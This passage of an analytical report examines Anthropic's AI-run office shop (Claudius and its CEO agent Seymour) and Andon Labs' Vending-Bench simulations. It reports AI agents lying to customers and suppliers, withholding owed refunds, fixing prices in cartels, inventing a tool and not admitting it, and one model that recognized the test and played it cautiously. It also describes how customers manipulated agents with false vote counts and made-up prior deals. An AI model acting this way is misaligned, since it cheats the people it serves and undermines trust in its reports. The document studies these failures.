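Discounts fell sharply even though the CEO, Seymour, approved nearly everything. If Claudius had asked for permission as often as it used to grant discounts, and Seymour had refused 11% of the time, discounts would have fallen by only 11%. Something else must explain most of the drop. Having to ask may have led Claudius to refuse more customers itself. Most of Seymour's refusals may also have been for discounts, and most of its approvals for refunds and credits. Or Seymour may have had little to do with the drop,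 since Anthropic also credits better prompts and says that staff were getting tired of pressing for deals. Breaking the requests down by type would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic did not do so.

If the CEO agent helped mainly because the shopkeeper had to ask it before giving discounts, an operator might get much of the same benefit from a form that requires the shopkeeper to write down a reason for each discount, without paying for a second agent to read it.

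### Whether total concessions fell

Refunds and credits can cost more than the discounts they replace, so the fall in discounts doesn't show that customers were getting less out of the shop. Let D, G, R and C be the numbers of discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour, and assume that Anthropic compared periods of equal length. The later numbers are then 0.2D, 0.5G, 3R and 2C. The total number of concessions fell if

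0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C.

The left side is the number of discounts and giveaways that disappeared, and the right side is the number of refunds and credits that Seymour added. For the total loss in dollars, each kind has to count for what it cost. If d, g, r and c are the average losses on each kind, and these averages stayed the same, the total loss fell if

0.8Dd + 0.5Gg > 2Rr + Cc.

If the averages changed, the comparison needs the new ones as well (marked with a prime here), and the total loss fell if

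0.2Dd′ + 0.5Gg′ + 3Rr′ + 2Cc′ < Dd + Gg + Rr + Cc.

A hypothetical shop shows how far the count and the cost can diverge. Every item is priced at $20, every discount is 25%, every refund is for the full price, and there are no giveaways or credits.

| | Number before | Revenue forgone before | Number after | Revenue forgone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% discounts | 100 | $500 | 20 | $100 |
| Full refunds | 10 | $200 | 30 | $600 |
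| Total | 110 | $700 | 50 | $700 |

If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, as they did under Seymour, the shop can make fewer than half as many concessions as before and still give up the same amount of revenue.

Whether the drop in discounts makes up for the rise in refunds depends on how common refunds were before. With 25% discounts, the shop breaks even if it used to make one refund for every ten discounts, and ends up worse off if refunds were more common than that. With 10% discounts, like the "legal influencer" code in phase one, one refund for every 25 discounts cancels the gain. If a store credit costs the shop its full value, as Anthropic assumes, halving giveaways makes up for doubling credits only if the shop used to make at least two giveaways for every credit of the same value.

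The loss also depends on what happened to the goods. If customers in the example returned everything in resalable condition, and the margin was 50%, each refund would cost the shop only its $10 profit, and the total loss would fall from $600 to $400.

The tripling of refunds may be partly a side effect of the payment links rather than generosity. When customers paid at pickup, an order that never arrived usually left nothing to refund. Once they prepaid, a failed order meant the shop had to return their money, as an honest shop would whoever was CEO.

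To settle the real case, Anthropic would have to publish the earlier count of each kind of concession, and the average loss on each before and after the CEO agent was added. Sales figures for both periods would help too, because the business was opening new machines. If sales had tripled, three times as many refunds would be the same refund rate. It would also help to know how many refunded customers kept the goods and how much of the store credit customers spent.

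Without those figures, total concessions seem somewhat more likely to have fallen than risen. Discounts were very common in the early days, and refunds were probably rare while customers paid at pickup. But this is a weak guess, because a few refunds on expensive special orders could outweigh dozens of discounts on snacks. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the CEO agent a single weekly dollar budget that covers discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits, so that switching from one to another gains nothing.

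### How Seymour came to agree

Seymour started out strict. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour would watch the margins, but then Claudius would explain that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. The two would go back and forth like this until they agreed on whatever they were discussing.

In these exchanges, Seymour heard the hardship story from Claudius, which the customer had already persuaded. The customer's unproven claim therefore reached Seymour as a colleague's recommendation. Once Seymour softened too, nobody in the conversation was defending the shop's interests. Seymour could also talk to staff on Slack, but neither company describes it checking a customer's story before granting an exception.

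A milder exchange in Andon Labs' safety report shows how little a CEO agent might add. A customer had suggested stocking gym membership cards. An operations agent told the CEO that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month "with zero risk", and promised a proposal within two hours. The CEO repeated both claims, called the idea an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" and told the agent to go ahead, without waiting for the proposal or asking where the $500 figure came from.

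### Testing the explanations

Anthropic says Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which "makes sense, given that they're the same underlying model". If the shared model were the whole problem, an operator could solve it by using another company's model as the CEO.

Recent research suggests that this would help less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. Suppose that the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. They then both accept a false claim at the rate

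p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If Claudius and Seymour each approved 30% of the requests they should refuse, and their errors were unrelated, 9% of bad requests would get past both. If they always made the same errors, 30% would get past both, and Seymour would add no protection. Using one method of reading models' judgements from their internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, 16.6% and 14.5% of bad requests would get through. Making Seymour stricter would help more than using a model from a different family. If Seymour approved only 15% of bad requests, with the correlation still at 0.36, about 10.4% would get through.

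The measured benefit of mixing model families was small too. Across 15 models, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. These models judged fixed factual claims without talking to each other, and two copies of one model probably share more errors than two different models from the same family. So the study may understate what Anthropic would have gained from using a different model as CEO.

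Seymour's approval rate is a more direct reason for doubt. If Seymour approved bad requests as readily as requests in general, an equally lenient CEO whose errors were completely unrelated to Seymour's would still have approved 89% of the bad requests. Other companies' models might well have been as lenient. In its safety report, Andon Labs described all its agents, including those running on OpenAI's models, as "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please.

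Petersson hypothesizes that the agents are helpful assistants "deep down", whatever role the prompt gives them. Anthropic similarly writes of the whole project that the models ran the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Andon Labs' more recent Vending-Bench tests give this some support. They included several Claude Opus models, which are larger than the Sonnet models that ran the shop. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well and Opus 4.8 did worse. Andon Labs attributed the decline to Anthropic removing training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Opus 5 then made more money than any other model, and scammers couldn't trick it into paying them.

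So a model's training can greatly affect how easily people exploit it. But this doesn't quite show that helpfulness training caused Seymour's leniency, because the training that Anthropic removed was an addition aimed at business, and the models differed in other ways. Opus 5 also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. An operator who replaced Seymour with Opus 5 might make fewer concessions but anger many customers who were owed refunds.

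Petersson also suggested that the conversation itself weakened Seymour's focus on profit. When the two agents talked for hours, their own messages filled their context windows and crowded out information from the outside world. On this view, Seymour's instruction to put profit first was still in its context, but as only a few lines among thousands.

Ko and Geiping (2026) tested something close to this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and tracked how each conversation changed. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the conversation started out similar to those of other models, then moved towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers didn't assign the models sides, and when they repeated the debates. Some models tended towards flattery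 and drew their partners into it. Claude Haiku, a small Claude model, tended to comment on the conversation itself.

Opinions were less predictable. In debates between different models, those from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba often moved towards moderate positions, but xAI's Grok held an extreme position to the end. Copies of the same model didn't reliably push each other to extremes. Long conversations clearly change how models talk, but they don't always make a model change its position. Seymour's retreat on margins therefore needs a further explanation, such as a partner that kept supplying sympathetic reasons and a model inclined to accept them.

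Other work on conversations between models supports the same conclusion. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes how eagerness to agree can make models settle on a wrong answer too early. It can also lead a model acting as judge, which was roughly Seymour's role, to echo the others instead of reasoning independently. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own work alone than when they debate without guidance. It also cites earlier experiments in which agents abandoned correct answers under peer pressure, even when the stronger models were in the majority.

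Training is probably the most important of these causes, and the long conversations made the problem worse. Using the same model for both jobs mattered mainly because the model was lenient. An operator with logs like Andon Labs' could test the effect of the long conversations fairly easily by giving old requests to the CEO agent again with an empty context. If it refused many more of them, the long conversations were the cause. If it approved about as many, the next thing to change would be the model or the prompt. Neither company has published such a test.

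Stopping the agents from negotiating would also make sense. Claudius could submit a short form listing the item, its cost, the proposed concession and any concessions the customer had already received. A fresh copy of the CEO agent could then approve or refuse the request, with no reply allowed, though a lenient model could still approve it on the first reading.

Reminders from outside helped the agents, although a permanent supervisor hadn't. Andon Labs found that when its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent about profit and asked whether its plans were feasible, the reminders were "an effective counterweight" to exploitative requests. During the Happy Hour, an agent had agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. It asked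 Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Seymour was supposed to remind Claudius about profit, but it spent much of its time in the same conversation as Claudius.

### All-night conversations

Staff sometimes came in to find that Seymour and Claudius had been talking all night. In one exchange Anthropic published, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and reported $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and added a list of metrics, including 27 notes about the journey. When Andon Labs sorted the agents' messages by similarity, one cluster consisted of religious and existential talk. Backlund complained that the two were wasting tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on sending each other endless emojis.

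Anthropic compared this to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", its name for how two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, drift into gratitude and mystical language. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several ended up in the same state. Models also become repetitive when they aren't running a shop. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive after starting from a single sentence, with no system instructions or shared memory.

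Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models gave safe answers more often on safety tests after these conversations, and gave the most aligned answers after reaching the blissful state. This is reassuring about how models handle dangerous requests, but it is only weak evidence about how they handle requests for discounts.

The grand language could also become panicked. Andon Labs' staff processed refunds by hand, and once they were slow to respond when customers were asking for their money. By its own count, the CEO agent had waited more than 30 minutes. It wrote in its reasoning about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs published the episode in August 2025 as an example of escalation, in which models talking to themselves or each other use more and more extreme language. It says the worst cases created such a sense of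 urgency that the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

That is a bad state for the agent that has to approve every financial decision. The episode may also help explain the refunds, because an agent that treats unhappy customers as an emergency will probably be generous with money to satisfy them. The CEO treated an unpaid refund as a threat to the survival of the business, much as Seymour had made "urgent service recovery" a priority in its message to Claudius.

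Anthropic eventually stopped the spiritual rambling with more aggressive prompting. Limiting how many messages the agents could exchange without human input would be a simpler safeguard, and it wouldn't depend on either agent following instructions.

### Whether the CEO helped

Anthropic concluded that the shop's profits "may have been in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it". Anthropic thought the CEO's pressure on the shopkeeper hadn't helped much and might have hurt, although a better-calibrated CEO could have helped more.

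The timing fits this view. At the end of August 2025, when the CEO agent had been in place for months, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. The Decoder reads Anthropic's chart as showing steady weekly profits only from October. The CEO agent might still have prevented larger losses in the meantime, but adding it was not enough to make the shop profitable.

Anthropic's own video is more favorable at first than the written report, but doesn't really contradict it. In the transcript from Learning Library, a speaker says that the business "stabilized after the introduction of the new agents" and changes to their underlying architecture. These changes seemed to have reduced losses, and the shop made a modest amount of money. But this was the combined result of the architecture changes and all the new agents, including Clothius, and the video also includes a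 later comment that the CEO and the store manager may have been too similar.

Learning Library's summary of the video goes further than the video. It credits the reorganization under Seymour with keeping the agents on task and making them better at spotting anomalies. In the transcript, the speaker who talks about spotting what is weird does so before anyone mentions Seymour, and doesn't say the CEO made the agents better at it.

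### Seymour's job in 2026

By June 2026, Seymour had moved on to new projects and was supervising less. Backlund told Latent Space that the CEO arrangement hadn't worked with the earlier models, but that with the latest Sonnet model the agents had divided the work "quite nicely". Claudius's price quotes had also improved, so it needed less supervision of its pricing.

This is further evidence against the idea that two copies of one model can't work together. The founders say both agents were running on the newer Sonnet, and the two worked together better once they had different jobs. But the model and the jobs changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Backlund also gave no new figures for discounts or refunds, and didn't say whether Claudius still needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions.

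Seymour was still giving orders. After the mix-up over the Amazon purchase, it told Claudius that they would have to talk about Claudius's job later, and Petersson half expected Seymour to fire Claudius.

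## Using newer models and firmer instructions

Seymour and Claudius worked together better in 2026, once they had a newer model. Upgrading the model is also the easiest change for an operator, because the tools, records and prompts can all stay as they are. But waiting for better models might not have replaced most of Anthropic's new procedures. The first upgrade did not stop agents like Claudius from giving things away, and simulations with later models suggest that operators may also have to worry about a shopkeeper that keeps money it owes to customers.

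### The models behind Claudius

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in phase one, then on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 in phase two. Anthropic's account of phase two doesn't date the switches. By June 2026 it was running on "the latest Sonnet model", according to Axel Backlund, who didn't give a version number when he spoke to Latent Space.

In phase two, Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new guardrails or classifiers, so no separate program screened a customer's made-up story before Claudius read it. The shop depended on a general-purpose model to notice the lie, on procedures that set out what it should check, and on the human who approved purchases.

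By 2026 the point about training was less clear. If Andon Labs was right that Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed some business training, then earlier Claude models had received roughly the kind of training Anthropic once proposed for a shopkeeper. Neither company has said whether the Sonnet model in the office shop received any.

### Sonnet 4 and the Happy Hour

Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report is the best evidence on whether a newer model was enough. By then, more than 500 people had used Andon Labs' seven machines, which ran on six different models, and had spent a little over $14,000, or roughly $28 each. This was a fairly small amount of trade, but on most days people at each site made more than one attempt to fool the agents or get them to misbehave.

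Andon Labs says its agents' common mistakes include overly optimistic pricing and giving discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to". The published lines of Claudius's phase one prompt had no rule about discounts, but the agents' behavior suggests that adding one might not have fixed the problem.

Andon Labs doesn't say how often this happened or which of the six models did it, so we can't tell from its report whether Sonnet 4 was any better than Sonnet 3.7. The report also doesn't cover Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later.

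The report does show how badly Sonnet 4 could go wrong, because the agent that held the Happy Hour ran on it. To drive sales, the agent priced everything at $1, including expensive special orders such as the Cybertruck. One customer saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy store credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, then asked for 1,000 of those credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit.

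Andon Labs compares the credit to a loan with abysmal interest. The agent took $1 and promised $50 of goods in return, which is 4,900% interest.

Better arithmetic would not have helped the agent, because it failed to see that store credit is a debt and that selling more of it would make the shop's position worse. It first misread Ben's request in a way that would have protected the shop, since he would have paid full price for his credit. It then calculated correctly and called the result "an incredible business investment". Ben only had to hold the agent to an offer it had already made to somebody else, and didn't need a false identity or a hardship story.

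The agent repeated the mistake when it later asked Andon Labs for guidance. It reported a balance of about $1,001 and warned of bankruptcy "without Ben's investment". If that balance included the $1,000 that Ben never paid, the shop had about a dollar.

The agent eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders. That worked for the Cybertruck, because a human would have had to approve and buy it. Cancelling is less reliable for credit, which a customer can spend on whatever is already in the machine. The agent had recorded Ben's purchase as an order, so it presumably cancelled that too, but Andon Labs doesn't mention it.

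The Happy Hour may not have happened at Anthropic's shop, so it shouldn't be counted among that shop's losses. Andon Labs anonymized its examples, and the name of the business doesn't identify the office. Claudius named its business "Vendings and Stuff", but agents on at least two different models used that name in Andon Labs' report, and so does the fictional company in Andon Labs' simulation. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space in 2026 that most AI labs now had a machine with its own instance of Claudius. The case is still good evidence of what Sonnet 4 could do in an office shop.

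Another agent on Sonnet 4 had similar trouble recognizing what a vending business can't do. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked it to find new language-processing algorithms. It wrote an email to MIT proposing a licensing partnership, and the email went no further only because a human reviewed it first.

### Firmer prompts and timely reminders

From the start, Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and Anthropic updated them for phase two based on what had gone wrong. Anthropic later wrote that "more aggressive prompting" had calmed Seymour down, and that better prompts had also helped with Claudius's tendency to give unwise discounts.

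Anthropic has not published these prompts, so another operator can't copy them. It also hasn't said when it introduced them, which model Claudius was using at the time, or how many discounts Claudius gave before and after. The 80% fall in discounts doesn't measure the effect of the prompts, because Anthropic measured it from the arrival of the CEO agent.

The staff also grew bored with haggling, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, according to Anthropic. This makes the effect of the prompts even harder to judge. If customers ask for half as many discounts and the agent agrees to the same share of requests, it will give half as many discounts, even with the old prompt. To tell whether a new prompt works, an operator should divide the number of discounts granted by the number requested.

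It isn't clear how Anthropic's success fits with Andon Labs' finding that agents ignored an explicit ban. Sonnet 4.5 may have followed instructions better than the models Andon Labs used in the summer. The later prompts may have been more specific, perhaps telling Claudius what to do when customers asked for discounts instead of just forbidding them. Or Claudius may still have broken the rule, but less often. Anthropic says only that the prompts "helped", which is consistent with any of these explanations.

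The reminders that Andon Labs found effective restated the profit goal and prompted the agent to consider whether its plan was feasible. The second part was probably more useful at the Happy Hour. The agent kept praising the deals as good business, so it hadn't forgotten that businesses need money, but the feasibility prompt made it compare what it had promised with what it had earned.

A reminder also comes at a better time than a standing instruction in the system prompt, which is given before customers send message after message explaining why their case is special. The reminder arrives later, when the agent is about to agree to something or has just agreed.

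But Andon Labs relied on its own staff and on well-meaning customers to remind the agent. At the Happy Hour, the agent wrote that Craig, a "trusted advisor", had warned it about its finances. An agent that takes good advice from one trusted customer can just as easily take bad advice from another. Ben, after all, had the agent's top trust score. Another of Andon Labs' agents set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

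An operator could get the same benefit without relying on customers by having software insert the reminder. Before the agent sends an offer, the software could show it the item's cost, the proposed price and the total it has given away that week, then prompt it to check whether the offer makes sense. Neither company has tested this. Andon Labs did ask its agents, in a scheduled daily message, to reflect on their goals and actions, which resembles the "structured reflection" Anthropic had suggested after phase one. Andon Labs used the message mainly to see what the agents were trying to do, and it doesn't report any effect on sales or discounts. A daily message would also come too late to stop a deal that takes ten minutes.

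Threats seem less useful. An agent running on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. Backlund warned it that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down permanently, and asked whether it was absolutely sure. The agent thanked him and promised to stop using the tool "going forward", but never admitted that it had made the tool up. This lie was about a tool rather than a discount, but an operator who threatens an agent over discounts might also get a promise to behave better without a correction of the false claim.

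### Better quotes by 2026

In a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Backlund said Claudius had become better at not quoting too low. Petersson had suggested a possible reason earlier in the interview. He said the phase one model came from before reinforcement learning "really took off", and behaved very much like an assistant. (He called it Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic says it was 3.7.) He said this had begun to change with newer models, which have had more training that rewards them for results.

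This is plausible, and the founders have watched these agents more closely than almost anyone. But it is the impression of the people who built the shop, without figures for margins or below-cost quotes. By then Claudius also had the research procedure, the inventory records and a different division of work with Seymour. And Backlund was talking about the price Claudius first quotes, not how well the newer model holds to that price when a customer claims it promised a discount.

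### Withheld refunds and fixed prices in a simulation

Andon Labs has tested newer models much more systematically in simulation, where many of them have the opposite problem. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for the location. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs drew on its real machines when it added suppliers that try to cheat, late deliveries and unhappy customers who demand refunds.

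Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average final balance of $8,018. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) recounts how the model lied to a customer to save money, promising a $3.50 refund and then not paying it because it reasoned that every dollar counted. In phase one, Claudius would probably have paid the refund and offered a discount code as well.

Opus 4.6 also fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several models run competing machines at one location. It got its rivals to coordinate, and bottled water rose to $3. Futurism quotes the model's reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

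In July 2026 Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, which competed in the arena against Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they started to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, gives the prices. All the models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated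 management and asked for a penalty. Management replied to every complaint that it might or might not act, and it never did.

Later models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reported that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models and reported that it tended to justify its misconduct. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

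Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) allows a wider comparison. The balances below are averages from runs in which each model was alone in the simulation, while the price fixing happened in the arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
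| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices in every arena game, invented supplier bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price fixing, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied about a refund |

GPT-6 Astra, the model that made the most money, never lied, so the other models' misconduct wasn't necessary to run a profitable machine. However, Andon Labs' remark about GPT-6 Astra covers lying, not how it handled refund requests.

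Andon Labs uses a fairly strict definition of a lie. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. One of Opus 5.5's lies easily meets this definition. The model was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

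An Anthropic employee used a similar trick to get $200 out of Claudius. In both cases, one side invents an earlier deal, and the other has no record to check it against and gives in.

### Fewer concessions and fair dealing

An operator who only counts concessions would rate Opus 4.6's broken promise of a refund as an improvement, because refunding a customer whose order never arrived counts as a concession.

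Suppose ten customers ask for a $20 refund, six because their orders never arrived and four with made-up claims. A lenient agent pays all ten and loses $80 to the false claims. A ruthless agent pays nobody and keeps the $120 it owes the six honest customers. The ruthless agent has made no concessions, but it has made six wrong decisions, compared with the lenient agent's four. The operator needs to count both the false claims that the agent paid and the valid claims that it refused, which takes more work because somebody has to check a sample of the refusals.

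Cutting discounts can make a shop fairer in one respect. When Claudius gave discounts to whoever pushed hardest, polite customers paid more for the same goods. Price fixing has the opposite effect, since every customer pays more. Price fixing isn't much of a risk for an office shop with no rival to collude with, but refunds are, especially if customers pay in advance.

Firm instructions may also work differently after an upgrade. Seymour stayed lenient despite its profit-first prompt. The prompt in Vending-Bench 2 tells a model that Andon Labs will judge it "solely on your bank account balance", and several newer models responded by refusing refunds. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but an operator who has written harsher prompts to restrain a lenient model should probably retest them before switching models, and should add a rule that the agent must pay refunds it owes.

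### How far the simulation applies to the office shop

None of this shows that Claudius cheated customers in 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. There are more specific reasons for caution about the office shop.

The Claude models that Andon Labs caught lying or fixing prices were mostly from the Opus line, whereas the office shop ran on Sonnet. The incentives also differed. In the simulation, only the year-end bank balance counts, so a model loses nothing by cheating a customer in the last week. But Claudius's customers were colleagues who could complain on Slack, and Andon Labs' staff processed refunds by hand.

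The simulated customers are also much simpler than real ones. Sales in Vending-Bench 2 depend on things like price, weather, season and the day of the week. Simulated customers may write to demand a refund, but they don't spend an afternoon trying to persuade the shopkeeper that they are influencers. Backlund told Latent Space that humans are "out of distribution", meaning they behave in ways the simulation doesn't cover. The founders had learned this in phase one, when the special orders surprised them. A model's success in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that it can resist Anthropic's staff.

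Some models also detect that they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article about a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. The model treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and finished 12th.

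A model that refuses a refund because it believes the customer is fictional might well refund a real customer. It might also behave better in a test than in a real shop if it thinks somebody is grading its honesty. Both possibilities make its conduct in the simulation harder to interpret.

The office shops have a milder version of the same problem. Andon Labs acknowledged in 2025 that placing its machines in AI companies, where people constantly try to trick them, might make its tests somewhat less realistic. It thought the free testing was worth it, but said it might look for less hostile locations if models became aware of how unusual their situation was.

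## Exploits that survived in Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's staff tired of pressing Claudius for discounts during phase two, largely because they had found other tricks. Anthropic describes five incidents: a vote about the CEO that went wrong, a contract for onions, attempts to buy cheap gold bars, a report of shoplifting, and sign-offs that customers got Claudius to add to all its messages. Some were deliberate attacks, but the shoplifting report may have been a sincere one that Claudius handled badly.

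Most of the countermeasures were designed for ordinary sales. Cost checks, prepayment and the CEO agent's approval help much less when someone wants Claudius to count votes or bet on the price of a vegetable.

### Unverified claims: the CEO vote

Claudius ran a staff vote on what to call the new CEO agent, later named Seymour. In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted this without any evidence. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now CEO of the business, apparently because it had confused naming the CEO with choosing one.

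Lukas Petersson told Latent Space a different version. One employee, who wanted the name "Jimmy Apples", convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for it. Claudius added 164,000 votes. Another employee later persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO and that he was the best candidate.

| | Anthropic | Petersson |
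|---|---|---|
| False claim about votes | A whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg" | All of Apple had voted for "Jimmy Apples" |
| How a naming vote became an election | Claudius mixed the two up after somebody suggested "Big Mihir" | The winner talked Claudius into it |
| Where the winner's support came from | A colleague's claim | Friends who voted for him |
| How it ended | The project's overseers took back control | The winner resigned the next day |
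| How Seymour got the job | The overseers had already lined it up | He doesn't remember |

Both accounts could be mostly true. The thread had hundreds of messages, so it could have contained more than one false claim, and Mihir may have resigned because the overseers wanted the job back. Petersson had also told the Apple story to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, with the same number of votes. But he was speaking from memory both times, and Anthropic's written account is probably more reliable on the order of events.

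How an operator could prevent a repeat depends on which account is right. If Claudius got confused on its own, a clearer ballot might have been enough. If a voter talked it into changing what the vote was for, the operator has to keep the rules somewhere voters can't change them. Checking that the votes were real wouldn't have helped in Petersson's version of the final round, since the winner's friends did vote for him.

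None of the phase two countermeasures suited this problem well. Seymour couldn't overrule Claudius because it didn't have the job yet, and a CRM doesn't keep track of votes. The closest was the tool for making Google forms, which can limit each account to one response, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius had this tool at the time. Even a rough check on the total would have exposed the Apple claim. A Latent Space host put Anthropic's staff at about 4,000 in 2026, so Claudius had accepted about 40 times as many votes as the company had employees, all from people at another company.

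Neither account says whether the human CEO gave any orders or got anything for free. If he had stayed, he could have approved discounts for himself, because Seymour later announced that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval.

Later agents may be harder to fool with claims like these. Lichtenberg describes a test in 2026 in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, before a conference. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially sanctioned. Vendo rejected the letter. This is only weak evidence of progress, because Lichtenberg doesn't say what the letter requested. The journalists had also asked for firearms and marijuana. If the letter requested something similar, Vendo may have refused because of the goods, which Claudius could already do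 in phase one.

### Unfamiliar deals: onions and gold bars

The engineer who wanted to lock in a price for January onions had asked a fairly reasonable question. A grocer could have quoted a price high enough to cover a likely rise, then bought the onions and delivered them.

Under Seymour's plan, he would instead buy the 400 pounds himself and settle any difference from $0.65 a pound with the shop. If onions cost P dollars a pound in January, the shop would owe him

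400 × (P − 0.65) dollars.

If the result were negative, he would owe the shop. If the price rose to $0.90, the shop would owe him 400 × $0.25, or $100.

| January price per pound | Engineer pays the supplier | Settlement | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | He pays the shop $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.90 | $360 | The shop pays him $100 | $260 |
| $1.50 | $600 | The shop pays him $340 | $260 |

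The last column shows that the engineer's final cost would be $260 whatever the market price of onions, so he had no reason to look for a cheap supplier. Seymour's message referred only to the "actual price", and the engineer would choose where to buy. He could have bought the most expensive onions in San Francisco and billed the shop for the difference. The shop could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but there was no limit on what it could lose.

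Several countermeasures should have caught this:

- **Research before quoting.** Seymour did look up wholesale prices, and $0.65 was the middle of the range it found. The research made the proposal look careful, but it could only tell Seymour what onions cost, not whether the shop should bet on them.
- **The 50% margin rule.** At a cost of $0.65, the rule requires a price of at least $1.30 a pound. An ordinary sale at that price would still have earned the shop $160 with onions at $0.90. But the shop wasn't selling anything under this contract, so there was no sale price to compare with the rule.
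- **CEO approval.** Seymour wrote the terms, so the agent that was supposed to review risky deals was the one proposing this one. According to Anthropic, neither agent saw any issues.
- **Human approval of purchases.** The shop wouldn't have bought any onions, so it would have had no purchase to submit for approval. A person would probably have noticed only in January, when the engineer asked for his money.

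Another employee stopped the deal by citing the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that Congress passed to ban trading in onion futures after two traders had cornered the market. Seymour apologized for "the initial overreach".

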